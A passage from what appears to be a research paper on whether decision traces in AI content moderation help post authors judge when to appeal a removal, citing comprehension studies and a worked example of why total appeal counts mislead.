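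These advantages follow from how a trace works, but none of the experiments above measured whether traces change appeals or make decisions seem fairer. Two offer indirect evidence about people without professional training. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people interpreted radiology reports with an AI's help. In cases where people tended to be wrong without help and the AI was right, 88.9% of final answers were correct when the AI gave an explanation and 76.4% when it didn't. Giving reasons might similarly help authors recognise that a removal was justified.

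Sekwenz and colleagues required participants to write down why each post was illegal, a task that resembles an appeal because both connect a post to a rule. The reasons they wrote were no better with either form of AI help than without it. Disputing a single answer is easier than writing a legal argument, so traces might still help even though those aids didn't.

A platform could test whether explanations help authors decide when to appeal by randomly varying its removal notices, but the total number of appeals would be a poor measure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 removals are mistakes. With a vague notice, authors appeal 20 of the mistakes and 180 of the justified removals. With a trace of the decision, they appeal 60 and 140. The total is 200 both times, even though appeals of mistaken removals have tripled. Perceived fairness could be even more misleading, because a convincing but false reason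 might raise it while discouraging appeals from authors whose posts broke no rule.
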